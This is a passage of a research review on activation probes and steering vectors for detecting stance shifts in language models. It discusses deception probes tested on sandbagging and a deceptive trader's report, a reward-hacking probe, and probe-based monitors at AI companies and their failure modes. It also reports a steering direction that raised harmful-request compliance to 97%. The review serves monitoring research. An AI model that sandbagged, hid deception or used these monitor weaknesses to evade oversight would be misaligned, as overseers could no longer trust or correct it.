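where pₖ is a component and wₖ the weight that the probe learned for it from the role-play data. Choosing S decides which differences between honest and deceptive answers the probe may use. The table gives the AUC for the two harder situations:

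| Probe | Trader's report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new situation, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that the activations contained enough information to detect deception in both situations. The role-play probe failed because it put its weight on the wrong components. With the right 8 to 15 of them, depending on the situation, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new situation. But Yoo and Skapars found those components with labelled examples from the new situation, which a developer wouldn't have for an unforeseen kind of deception.

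The role-play data alone gave no simple way to find them. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. The components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the new situation didn't reliably work either, and in sandbagging they did worse than guessing. This is probably because some components separate honest from deceptive answers in both situations but with opposite signs, so the weight learned from role-play moves the score in the wrong direction.

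Yoo and Skapars improved the probe by selecting components according to what they responded to. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples. The model described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the trader's report, but only 25% for sandbagging. When the trader was questioned directly, the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

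The experiment covers one model and one training set, so the 78% may not hold elsewhere, but the method would be easy to try on a partisan probe. If one of the probe's components contrasted numbered lists with casual remarks, a researcher could drop that component before fitting the weights. Mahadik and Skapars' probes, built on directions along which assigned roles differ, also transferred better because they discarded most of the activation.

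Reading examples can also help check a finished direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. The interpretability company computed the probe's direction from simple, artificial code examples, then looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. A direction that captured only the style of the code examples would be unlikely to activate strongly on these texts. But the highest-scoring texts don't show what produces a score near the alarm threshold, where style could matter more.

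### Internal monitors in use in 2026

Companies use such probes mainly as a first check that takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

They trained on harmless security questions as well as on attacks and ordinary requests, which removes one of the shortcuts in Wang and colleagues' data. Long prompts caused a different failure. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, which often included whole code repositories. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even if each of its tokens scores 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only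 about 0.001.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed only 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A detector of stance shifts could also miss a single partisan sentence in a long system prompt, unless it reads the activation only at the end.

The selected probe's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the prompt's subject. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, and it caught 91.4% of short attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks. If all the others are ordinary coding prompts, the probe raises about 69 false alarms and 57% of its alarms are correct. If the others are all questions about security, it raises about 664 false alarms and only 12% of its alarms are correct. A stance detector would be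 in something like the second case, because many of the prompts it should not flag would be about politics.

In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified prompts from their text with a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%), so the results don't show that activations reveal anything that can't be detected from the text. The probe's advantage was its cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

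Anthropic and OpenAI also combine probes with language models. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares Google DeepMind's system with one from Anthropic that reads all layers of the model instead of one, and judges the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic's system targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first stage of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

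Anthropic has a reason besides cost to monitor a model's internal activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more in future, which makes internal monitoring more urgent.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the description must have captured. The descriptions mentioned user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model being studied could infer from context. This complicates stance detection,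 because a description that mentions conservative views might refer to the user rather than the position the model is about to take.

The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about AI monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

### Controls for a stance detector

The failures of safety probes suggest six controls for anyone who wants to detect stance shifts:

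| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe recognises individual prompts, or looks good only because the researcher picked the best of many layers |
| Text-only baseline | The words alone predict the label just as well |
| Held-out topics | The probe has learned which topics go with each side |
| Paraphrases with the stance fixed | The score follows the phrasing |
| Same wording with the stance reversed | The score follows the vocabulary |
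| Neutral prompts in unusual formats | The probe flags whatever is unfamiliar |

The first control, shuffling the labels, is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher combines each of 20 system prompts with 100 questions and holds back a fifth of the questions for testing. Every system prompt then occurs in both the training and the test data, so the probe can score almost 100% by recognising the prompts. Shuffling the labels among the 20 prompts would reveal this, because the probe would still score well on random labels. Shuffling them among all 2,000 activations would hide it, because activations from the same prompt would no longer share a label. Neither kind of shuffling detects a reliance on wording, because both also break the link between wording and label. Wang and colleagues' probes would therefore probably have passed this control.

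The text-only baseline has to be strong. The preference probe on Gemma looked much better against a tiny embedding model than against a large one. The baseline also has to be trained on the same labels as the probe and tested on the same unfamiliar data, a comparison that is missing for naive Bayes. If the text classifier does equally well, the probe hasn't detected anything that can't be found in the text itself, though it may still be worth using because it takes less compute.

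Holding out topics means, for example, training on taxes and abortion and testing on gun control. The held-out prompts should also come from a different source, since Wang and colleagues' probes failed when the collection changed. Evaluators should fix the alarm threshold before looking at the new topic and report how many shifts the detector catches at that threshold, because an AUC for the new topic alone would stay the same if all of that topic's scores rose by the same amount.

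The paraphrase control involves rewording both prompts that shift the model's stance and prompts that don't, then measuring the model's decisions again. The second measurement is needed because a paraphrase can itself change the decisions, and only paraphrases that leave them unchanged belong in the test.

Reversing the stance while keeping the same words is harder, because most pairs of opposite instructions differ in a word that reveals the stance, such as "stricter" or "looser". Changing only the word order avoids this problem. "Prefer the Republican's plan to the Democrat's" and "Prefer the Democrat's plan to the Republican's" contain the same words, so a baseline that counts single words can't distinguish them. If the model's choices differ between the two prompts but the probe's score doesn't, the probe is responding to the mention of the parties.

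Separating wording from stance takes both kinds of rewriting. Suppose formal prompts that shift the model's stance score 0.9, and casual prompts that don't shift it score 0.1. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 classifies all of these prompts correctly. But if formal prompts that don't shift the stance score 0.7, and casual prompts that do shift it score 0.3, the detector gets both wrong. Formality changes the score by 0.6 and a stance shift changes it by only 0.2, but the original data couldn't show this because every formal prompt shifted the stance and no casual prompt did.

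The neutral prompts for the last control should include tables, computer code, other languages and very long documents. Some should also contain political vocabulary that doesn't change the model's decisions, such as a request to list every party's candidates in a table. These prompts play the same role as the question about killing a Python process. A few dozen prompts are not enough, because a detector that raises no false alarms on *n* independent prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, half of the alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Showing that the rate for one format is below that level takes about 330 prompts with no false alarms.

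## Separating several moral and political dimensions

A detector built on one liberal–conservative direction can show that a model has moved left or right, but not on which questions. It can also miss opposing shifts that cancel out. Suppose a system prompt makes a model favour higher taxes on the rich, which moves its score one unit left, and longer prison sentences, which moves it one unit right. The projection score stays the same, although the model now answers both sets of questions differently. Separate directions for separate values would solve this, provided that a change in one value doesn't change the scores for the others.

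### Four political axes

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the left–right axis with four axes from 8values, an online political quiz. They collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that rates the slant of news outlets, and had GPT-4o comment on them from either end of an axis, which gave about 10,000 statements. They ran these statements through eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token.

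| Axis | Left end | Right end | Topics | Best probe accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics | 99.1% |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting, guns, abortion, free speech | 91.6% |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues | 96.5% |

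Logistic regression was the most accurate of the three methods used to compute a direction for each axis, with an average accuracy over the four axes of 92–96%, depending on the model. The difference of class means reached 64–92%, and the first principal component of the differences between paired left and right statements reached 50–84%. All these figures come from the best layer for each axis.

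The civil axis had the lowest logistic-regression accuracy in all eight models, perhaps because its labels conflict. The left end stands for autonomy and the right end for regulation, but on guns the American right wants less regulation. GPT-4o had to write as a left-leaning assistant that supports liberty, and those two requirements conflict on this topic.

Hu and colleagues want to remove a similar confound. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for pro-market statements (the right end of the economic axis) overlapped with those for pro-liberty statements (the left end of the civil axis). Libertarians hold both views, but a probe trained to separate all left-leaning statements from all right-leaning ones has to put the two views on opposite sides.

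The cosine between their directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) fell from 0.85 at layer 8 to −0.17 at layer 28. They conclude that their method separates the two concepts in deeper layers. But they computed the directions the same way at both layers, so the drop comes from the depth, not from the use of four axes. The 0.85 also comes from the principal-component method, the least accurate of the three. A principal component has no inherent sign, so if it barely separated left from right at layer 8, the choice of which end to call left was nearly arbitrary.

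### Whose leaning the four probes detect

High accuracy on these statements doesn't show that the probes detect the model's own stance. In the detection task, the model reads a finished statement followed by "The leaning is", and the probe predicts whether the statement leans left or right. The task never varies the model's own position, and a model that supports a wealth tax and one that opposes it should both recognise an argument for the tax as left-leaning. The added words also prepare the model to label the text, and they improved accuracy the most of the three prompt additions that Hu and colleagues tried.

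The probes were also tested on unfamiliar text, using statements based on the 8values questionnaire and on a bias-rating page from AllSides. A probe trained on a single left–right axis had done fairly well on familiar statements but lost accuracy on these, while the four separate probes stayed accurate, which suggests that separate axes help. However, the new statements were only partly unfamiliar, because the definitions of the axes had also come from 8values and the headlines from AllSides.

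Hu and colleagues also tested every probe on the new statements from all four axes together, and they treat high accuracy there as a success. High accuracy on this test would be a failure for a detector that has to show which value changed, because an economic probe that also classifies statements about abortion is measuring a general left–right leaning.

Steering Mistral 7B moderately to the right along the economic direction produced text describing inheritance as "a fantastic way to pass on assets", and steering it to the left produced doubts about whether inherited wealth is legitimate. Steering slightly harder to the right made the text incoherent. These examples apply an economic direction to an economic question, so they don't show whether steering would also have changed the model's answers on immigration or abortion.

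Hu and colleagues steered a model to the right and asked it whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout step to the activations of earlier layers, to find the most likely next token at each layer. Steering shifted the prediction to "negative", but in the last two layers this gave way to "subject", which can begin an answer that calls the question subjective. If a prompt had the same effect, a probe on an earlier layer would register a move to the right even though the model declined to take a side.

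### Moral foundations in vignettes and Reddit posts

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides stances by moral concern instead of policy area. It distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of the first five in seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

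They started from a published set of one-sentence vignettes, such as one in which a boy laughs at an amputee on the subway. They used GPT-5 mini to expand the set to a little over 200 violations of each moral foundation, plus as many breaches of mere social convention. The direction for care is the average activation for violations of care minus the average for breaches of convention. The contrast is well chosen because both groups of sentences have the same form and describe someone misbehaving.

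Yu and colleagues then projected Reddit posts onto these directions. Human annotators had labelled each post with a foundation or as non-moral, and none of the posts had been used to find the directions. In the base models, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the layer with the widest separation on the same posts.

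They nevertheless describe the foundations as highly separable. An AUC of 0.61 is evidence that the directions carry over from vignettes to ordinary writing, but it is far too low to use for an alarm. The sign of the score difference is also unreliable. In base Llama 3.1 8B, posts about a foundation scored below the non-moral posts in 33% of layers, averaged over the five foundations, compared with only 4% in the instruction-tuned version.

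Some pairs of foundations are harder still to tell apart. When Yu and colleagues compared loyalty directly with authority, the scores of the two groups of posts differed by only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations at the best layer, depending on the model. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58, so a detector could hardly tell whether a prompt had raised a model's concern for loyalty or for authority. Sanctity, however, was well separated from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models.

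These directions have the same limit as the four political probes. They separate texts by the kind of wrong described, but they don't measure how much weight the model gives it.

### What the foundation directions consist of

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to interpret the directions in four models. For each foundation and layer, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's, collected the web texts that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe each feature from those texts. Experts in the theory checked the descriptions that GPT-5.1 had linked to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

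Some features seem to fit their moral category. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one feature for care responds to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. Other features seem to track topic or style. Those listed under authority include one for job titles containing "assistant", which activates on "assistant professor", and one for polite, expert-sounding explanations. A feature for the quality of scientific evidence is listed under fairness. A detector that used these features could report a rise in respect for authority because the model had adopted an expert tone, much as Tam's partisan direction picked up formal writing.

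The researchers also steered each model along the foundation directions and measured its answers to a moral questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose nearly linearly with steering strength, but the increase could be small. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope was 1.42 points per unit of relative strength, so the strongest steering, a fifth of the activation's usual length, raised the score by about 0.28 points. Steering with the ten autoencoder features had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

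In this experiment, Yu and colleagues report the score only for the foundation they steered. If steering along the care direction also raised the fairness and authority scores, the direction would not reliably indicate which value had shifted.

The researchers tested whether moral steering affects politics, using a direction that runs from authority to care. People who put more weight on authority tend to be more conservative, so steering a model towards care should make it describe itself as more liberal. This happened in only 4 of the 14 models, so a change along a moral direction doesn't reliably predict a change in declared politics. Scores on a separate questionnaire about personal values moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. The researchers suggest that a single question about ideology is noisy, and that many instruction-tuned models have learned not to state a political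 position.

### A component that the foundations share

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how much the foundation directions overlap in three models from the open OLMo family. Two were dense models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. For each of six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic.

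The probes were almost perfectly accurate, though on only 16 test sentences each. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two foundations' directions averaged 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. The directions are therefore mostly distinct but overlap somewhat. The cosine would be close to 1 if the model had a single direction for "this is a moral matter", and close to 0 if it kept the foundations entirely separate.

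To test whether any six probes would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built another six in the same way for non-moral properties, such as tense, sentiment and grammatical correctness. Their average cosine was 0.013, but it rose to 0.53 when the same kind of non-moral examples were all contrasted with one shared set of neutral sentences. The choice of neutral text can therefore create an overlap twice as large as the moral one, so finding separate directions requires carefully matched pairs.

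We don't yet know what the shared part represents. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences is missing. If the shared part is emotional intensity, a prompt that only made a conversation more heated would raise all six scores. With cosines of 0.26 between the six directions, a shift of size 1 along their shared direction would add about 0.62 to each score.

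The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns for individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but the test was too weak to rule it out. Six items can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. The paper reports that care and sanctity most often ended up in the same cluster. But in all three layers for which it prints cosines, these two were less alike than the average pair, so they may have been clustered together only because the others had already merged. Loyalty and authority had the highest cosine in two of the three layers, which fits Yu and colleagues' difficulty in telling them apart.

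Repeating the procedure with 30 of the published vignettes gave a more worrying result. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the care directions from the vignettes and the original sentences had a cosine of just 0.19, and the authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. Reblitz-Richardson takes these positive values as a sign that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. Yet with the same method, directions for *different* foundations in the original sentences had an average cosine of 0.41, measured a few layers earlier. A care direction may therefore resemble the authority direction from its own dataset more than the care direction from another. These estimates are noisy because there are only five vignettes per foundation, but a detector would need much better agreement to identify which value shifted.

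An alarm threshold set on one style of text may also fail on another. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the probes to short stories about dilemmas, each probe still scored the moral text above its neutral partner more than 95% of the time. But with the threshold from the original sentences, the authority and loyalty probes performed close to chance, because the change of style had shifted all the scores.

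Each dilemma sets two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and found that about 12% of a probe's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral conflict, but also finds that much of it probably reflects the difference between stories and plain statements. Either way, scores for the separate foundations would capture little of what changes when a model faces a dilemma.

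### Correcting for the overlap

Overlapping directions produce false readings. For example, the care and authority directions might each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.26 with each other, which is the average for pairs of directions at layer 7 of the smaller OLMo model. (The measured cosine for this pair was 0.19.) If a prompt moves the activations by 1 along the care direction and changes nothing else, the care score rises by 1 and the authority score by 0.26. Someone who looked at each score separately would wrongly conclude that the model had also become somewhat more concerned with authority.

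Solving for both shifts together removes the error. If *a* is the true shift on care, *b* the true shift on authority and *c* the cosine, the two readings are

r_care = a + c·b

r_authority = c·a + b

and therefore

a = (r_care − c·r_authority) / (1 − c²)

b = (r_authority − c·r_care) / (1 − c²)

With readings of 1 and 0.26, the second formula gives *b* = (0.26 − 0.26) / 0.93 = 0, as it should. The table shows what happens in some other cases:

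| What the prompt changes | True shifts (care, authority) | Raw readings | After solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care only | 1, 0 | 1, 0.26 | 1, 0 |
| Both upwards | 1, 1 | 1.26, 1.26 | 1, 1 |
| Care up, authority down | 1, −1 | 0.74, −0.74 | 1, −1 |
| Liberty only | 0, 0 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.21, 0.21 |

In the last row, liberty also has a cosine of 0.26 with both the care and authority directions. The equations leave liberty out, so its effect appears in the estimates for care and authority. Adding liberty as a third unknown would fix this case, but nobody can list everything that might move the activations. Emotional intensity, formality or the mention of a police officer would cause the same error if they overlapped with the directions.

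The formulas also assume that the new prompt does not change the directions, which the experiments with assigned roles give good reason to doubt. The estimates also become noisier when two directions nearly coincide. If the activations vary equally in all directions, using the formulas increases the random error in each estimate by only about 4% at a cosine of 0.26, but more than triples it at a cosine of 0.95.

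The correction also assumes that a change in care moves the activations along the care probe's weights. Those weights give the best direction for reading care, but the activations may move in a different direction when care changes. In the OLMo models, the cosine between probe weights and differences of class means was only about 0.7. Suppose a change in care doesn't affect the authority score, even though the two probes' weights overlap. The raw readings of 1 for care and 0 for authority are then correct, but the correction changes them to 1.07 and −0.28, which shows a fall in authority that didn't happen.

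Measuring the false readings would be safer than calculating them from cosines. One could find prompts that change a model's decisions about care but not about authority, record how far each prompt moves every probe's score, and do the same for the other values. The measured figures would replace *c* in the equations, with one figure for the effect of care on the authority score, for example, and another for the effect of authority on the care score. This requires prompts whose effects on the model's decisions are known, and none of these studies used any.

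### Probes for five ethical frameworks

A prompt might also change how a model reasons about right and wrong, for example by making it give more weight to consequences than to rules. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The sets cover deontology (rules and duties), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. Every question had two possible answers, A and B.

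Xu and colleagues trained a probe on one set and tested it on the others. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice questions, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the models don't represent ethics as a single scale from good to bad, because if they did, every probe would work on every set.

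But the sets differ in task as well as in ethics. The virtue questions ask whether a behaviour fits a character trait, and the utilitarian ones ask which of two situations is preferable. Someone can recognise that a behaviour is greedy without judging whether it is wrong. Transfer between these tasks could therefore be poor even if the model had a single good–bad scale.

The probes were also overconfident on unfamiliar sets, where their average confidence could exceed their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. For example, a probe could be 95% confident on average but right only half the time. High confidence from a deontology probe is therefore not evidence that a question is about duties.

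Xu and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between probes predicts unstable answers. They computed a conflict score from the deontology and utilitarianism probes:

conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the two probes, and each confidence *c* is 2|p − 0.5|. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, the conflict is zero because the second probe's confidence is zero. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, for questions with high and low conflict, and measured how evenly the answers split between A and B.

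Higher conflict was correlated with less stable answers in all three models. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral 7B, 0.32 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.29 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so conflict accounted for 8–13% of the variance. This could be useful, since a prompt can probably shift an answer more easily if the model was already undecided. But sampling ten answers measures instability directly, and the probes would have to predict it well enough to make sampling unnecessary.

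The paper's follow-up tests cast doubt on what the probes detect. The probes fail the paraphrase control because their predictions often changed when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the model chose A over B but didn't make its moral judgments more accurate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hard questions could cause both the disagreement between probes and the unstable answers, and that they didn't control for difficulty.

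The steering result suggests that both probes may partly detect which letter the model is about to choose. If so, they would tend to disagree when the model is close to evenly split between A and B, and their disagreement would correlate with unstable answers even without any conflict between duties and consequences. Swapping which answer is labeled A and which is labeled B would test this. A probe for deontology should classify each answer the same way after the swap, while a probe for the letter would reverse its classifications.

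## Emotion vectors that move political answers, and what steering can prove

Researchers can find directions for joy or anger in a model's activations the same way they find directions for ideology. Adding one of these emotion directions can change which policies the model supports, and a detector that reads only a political direction might miss the cause.

Anthropic (2026) found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's output. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues studied such vectors in two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They found that the main axis among the vectors runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions on this axis correlated with pleasantness at up to 0.76 in Apertus and up to 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

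### Emotion steering on the Wahl-O-Mat

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, ICML 2026) added emotion directions to open models and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that German voters use before elections. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 policy statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how well their positions match the user's answers.

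Two of the three models hardly responded to steering. Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into one answer on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%, so only about four statements could move in Qwen and two in Gemma. Mistral 7B's answers varied enough to test, and its emotion vectors passed the diagnostic check. Pleasant emotions moved its answers to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right. However, the party ranking did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

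Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias affects concrete policy questions but not partisan identity. The ranking could also have stayed stable because too few answers changed to alter it. The Wahl-O-Mat gives a party two points for the same answer as the user, one if only one of them is neutral, and none for the opposite answer. Changing one answer from "disagree" to "agree" therefore changes the gap between two parties by at most four points, so a party with a ten-point lead stays ahead after any two such changes.

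Steering a model towards joy might also change its answers without changing its politics, by making it agree more often. If agreeing is the left-leaning answer on 22 statements and the right-leaning one on 16, extra agreement moves the total to the left. Models can have a general bias towards yes or no. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading models, and two of them voted no on 83–94%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Rewriting half of the Wahl-O-Mat's statements as their opposites would separate a political shift from a change in how readily the model agrees.

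Barmettler's results also limit what we can conclude from any questionnaire. On 75 abstract policy questions, models agreed more with further-left politicians, but this left lean did not carry over to the referendums.

Hollbeck and colleagues used the same method to find a direction that contrasts duty-based with consequence-based moral reasoning. In Mistral, steering along it shifted answers on a moral-reasoning test as predicted (a slope of −0.50 per scenario, p = 0.011), and steering strength correlated with stance at −0.97. It had no such effect on either of the two political tests. In Gemma, it didn't even affect the moral-reasoning test. Intuition therefore seems a poor guide to which directions a detector should include, since one might have expected moral reasoning to matter more for politics than mood does.

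Emotion steering also has side effects outside politics. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues steered four models and found that steering toward joy increased preferential bias.

### Where a political probe would register the effect

Suppose a researcher adds an emotion direction *e* to the residual stream at layer 14. If *e* is at right angles to the political direction, the political score at that layer doesn't change. But later layers process the altered stream. If they add 0.3 units along the political direction for every unit of *e*, adding *e* at strength 4 raises the political score at layer 20 by 1.2. A political probe would therefore detect the shift at layer 20 but not at layer 14.

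Neither probe would show that an emotion caused a stance shift, but a detector only has to register the shift. Adding an emotion probe would help explain the shift but would also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so a request for help with a condolence letter would presumably score high without any change in the model's political stance.

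The later political probe could still fail. If joy only makes the word "agree" more likely, the answers may change while the political score stays the same. Recording the score at several layers during emotion steering, along with the answers, would show whether the two change together.

### What a successful push leaves open

A probe may predict a label from a direction in the activations even when steering along that direction has little effect, and steering may work where a probe predicts poorly. In the lawmaker experiments, some late attention heads predicted the labels well, but steering them hardly changed the essays. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that a deep layer best revealed whether a moral dilemma spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, but steering there was ineffective, so they steered at a middle layer.

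Successful steering doesn't single out one direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For a small push *v*, the change in the output is roughly *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector *v₀* has no effect on the output, so that *Jv₀* = 0, then

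J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors *v* and *v* + *v₀* steer equally well.

Two vectors with the same steering effect can be very different as probes. Suppose an activation has two entries and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the activation then has the same effect on the output, although the angle between the vectors is 79 degrees. If a prompt raises only the second entry by 1, the first probe's reading stays the same and the second's rises by 5. That rise would be a false alarm, because the output hasn't changed.

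Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Two ways of computing the steering vector gave vectors whose cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation at most. These tests are weaker than the argument, because two vectors also have similar effects when neither has much effect. That may well be the case for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since those vectors point in partly opposite directions.

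Even a direction that controls a value may not be the route by which a prompt changes it. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied ten human values, such as tradition and power, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a direction for each value from answers that expressed it without being told to, and another from answers under a system prompt that gave it priority. They then removed from each direction the part that it shared with the other. The table shows how much steering raised the matching score on a six-point questionnaire, averaged over the ten values and five languages:

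| Steering vector | Average rise |
|---|---|
| From unprompted answers | 1.74 |
| From prompted answers | 2.21 |
| From unprompted answers, overlap removed | 0.47 |
| From prompted answers, overlap removed | 1.62 |

The prompted direction kept most of its effect without the overlap. A probe made from a model's default answers could therefore miss much of what a system prompt does.

Using prompted answers instead would create a different problem. The difference between the prompted and unprompted directions was similar across the ten values (average cosine 0.476) and seems to represent obedience to instructions. When Han and colleagues added it to Llama 3.1 8B under system prompts that encouraged compliance, the success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A political probe that included this component might respond to forceful system prompts on any subject.

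### When damage looks like a change of view

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven models in 14 languages and applied strong steering to one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, through a quarter of its attention heads. Before steering, the best single head distinguished liberal from conservative texts with 90% accuracy. In English, steering moved the model's position on the 62-statement Political Compass Test towards the intended side under all 11 phrasings of the prompt. The steering vectors came from English texts but also shifted answers in four other languages.

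Many of those answers became unusable, though. The table gives the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers at the highest strength:

| Language | Unsteered | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

In Romanian, only about 25 of the 62 answers could be scored under conservative steering. The scoring formula starts from a small positive constant on each axis. If missing answers count as zero, a model that answered nothing would score as slightly right-wing and authoritarian, so missing answers could look like a conservative shift.

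The outcome measure can also miss damage to the text. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to reduce political bias in two 7-billion-parameter models and measured the bias partly by counting words such as "equality" and "traditional". A text with none of the counted words scores zero for bias, even if it is gibberish. They also scored fluency, which guards against the worst cases. Their best result, a 50% reduction in social bias, came at strength 1.0, and stronger steering worked less well.

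Random vectors of the same length are a good check here too. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), random vectors sometimes changed a model's count from one to zero or its answer from yes to no, because destroying information is enough to cause such changes. Random vectors needed more strength to do this than the intended vectors did, so the researchers kept all steering below the strength at which random vectors began to succeed. The same rule would suit questionnaires on which a model damaged by steering might change its answer from "agree" to "disagree".

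Checks for coherence need to match the task. Han and colleagues used the highest steering strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than five points. This is sensible, but an English exam wouldn't have revealed the Romanian refusals. Counting unusable answers to the political questions themselves, in every language tested, would be better.

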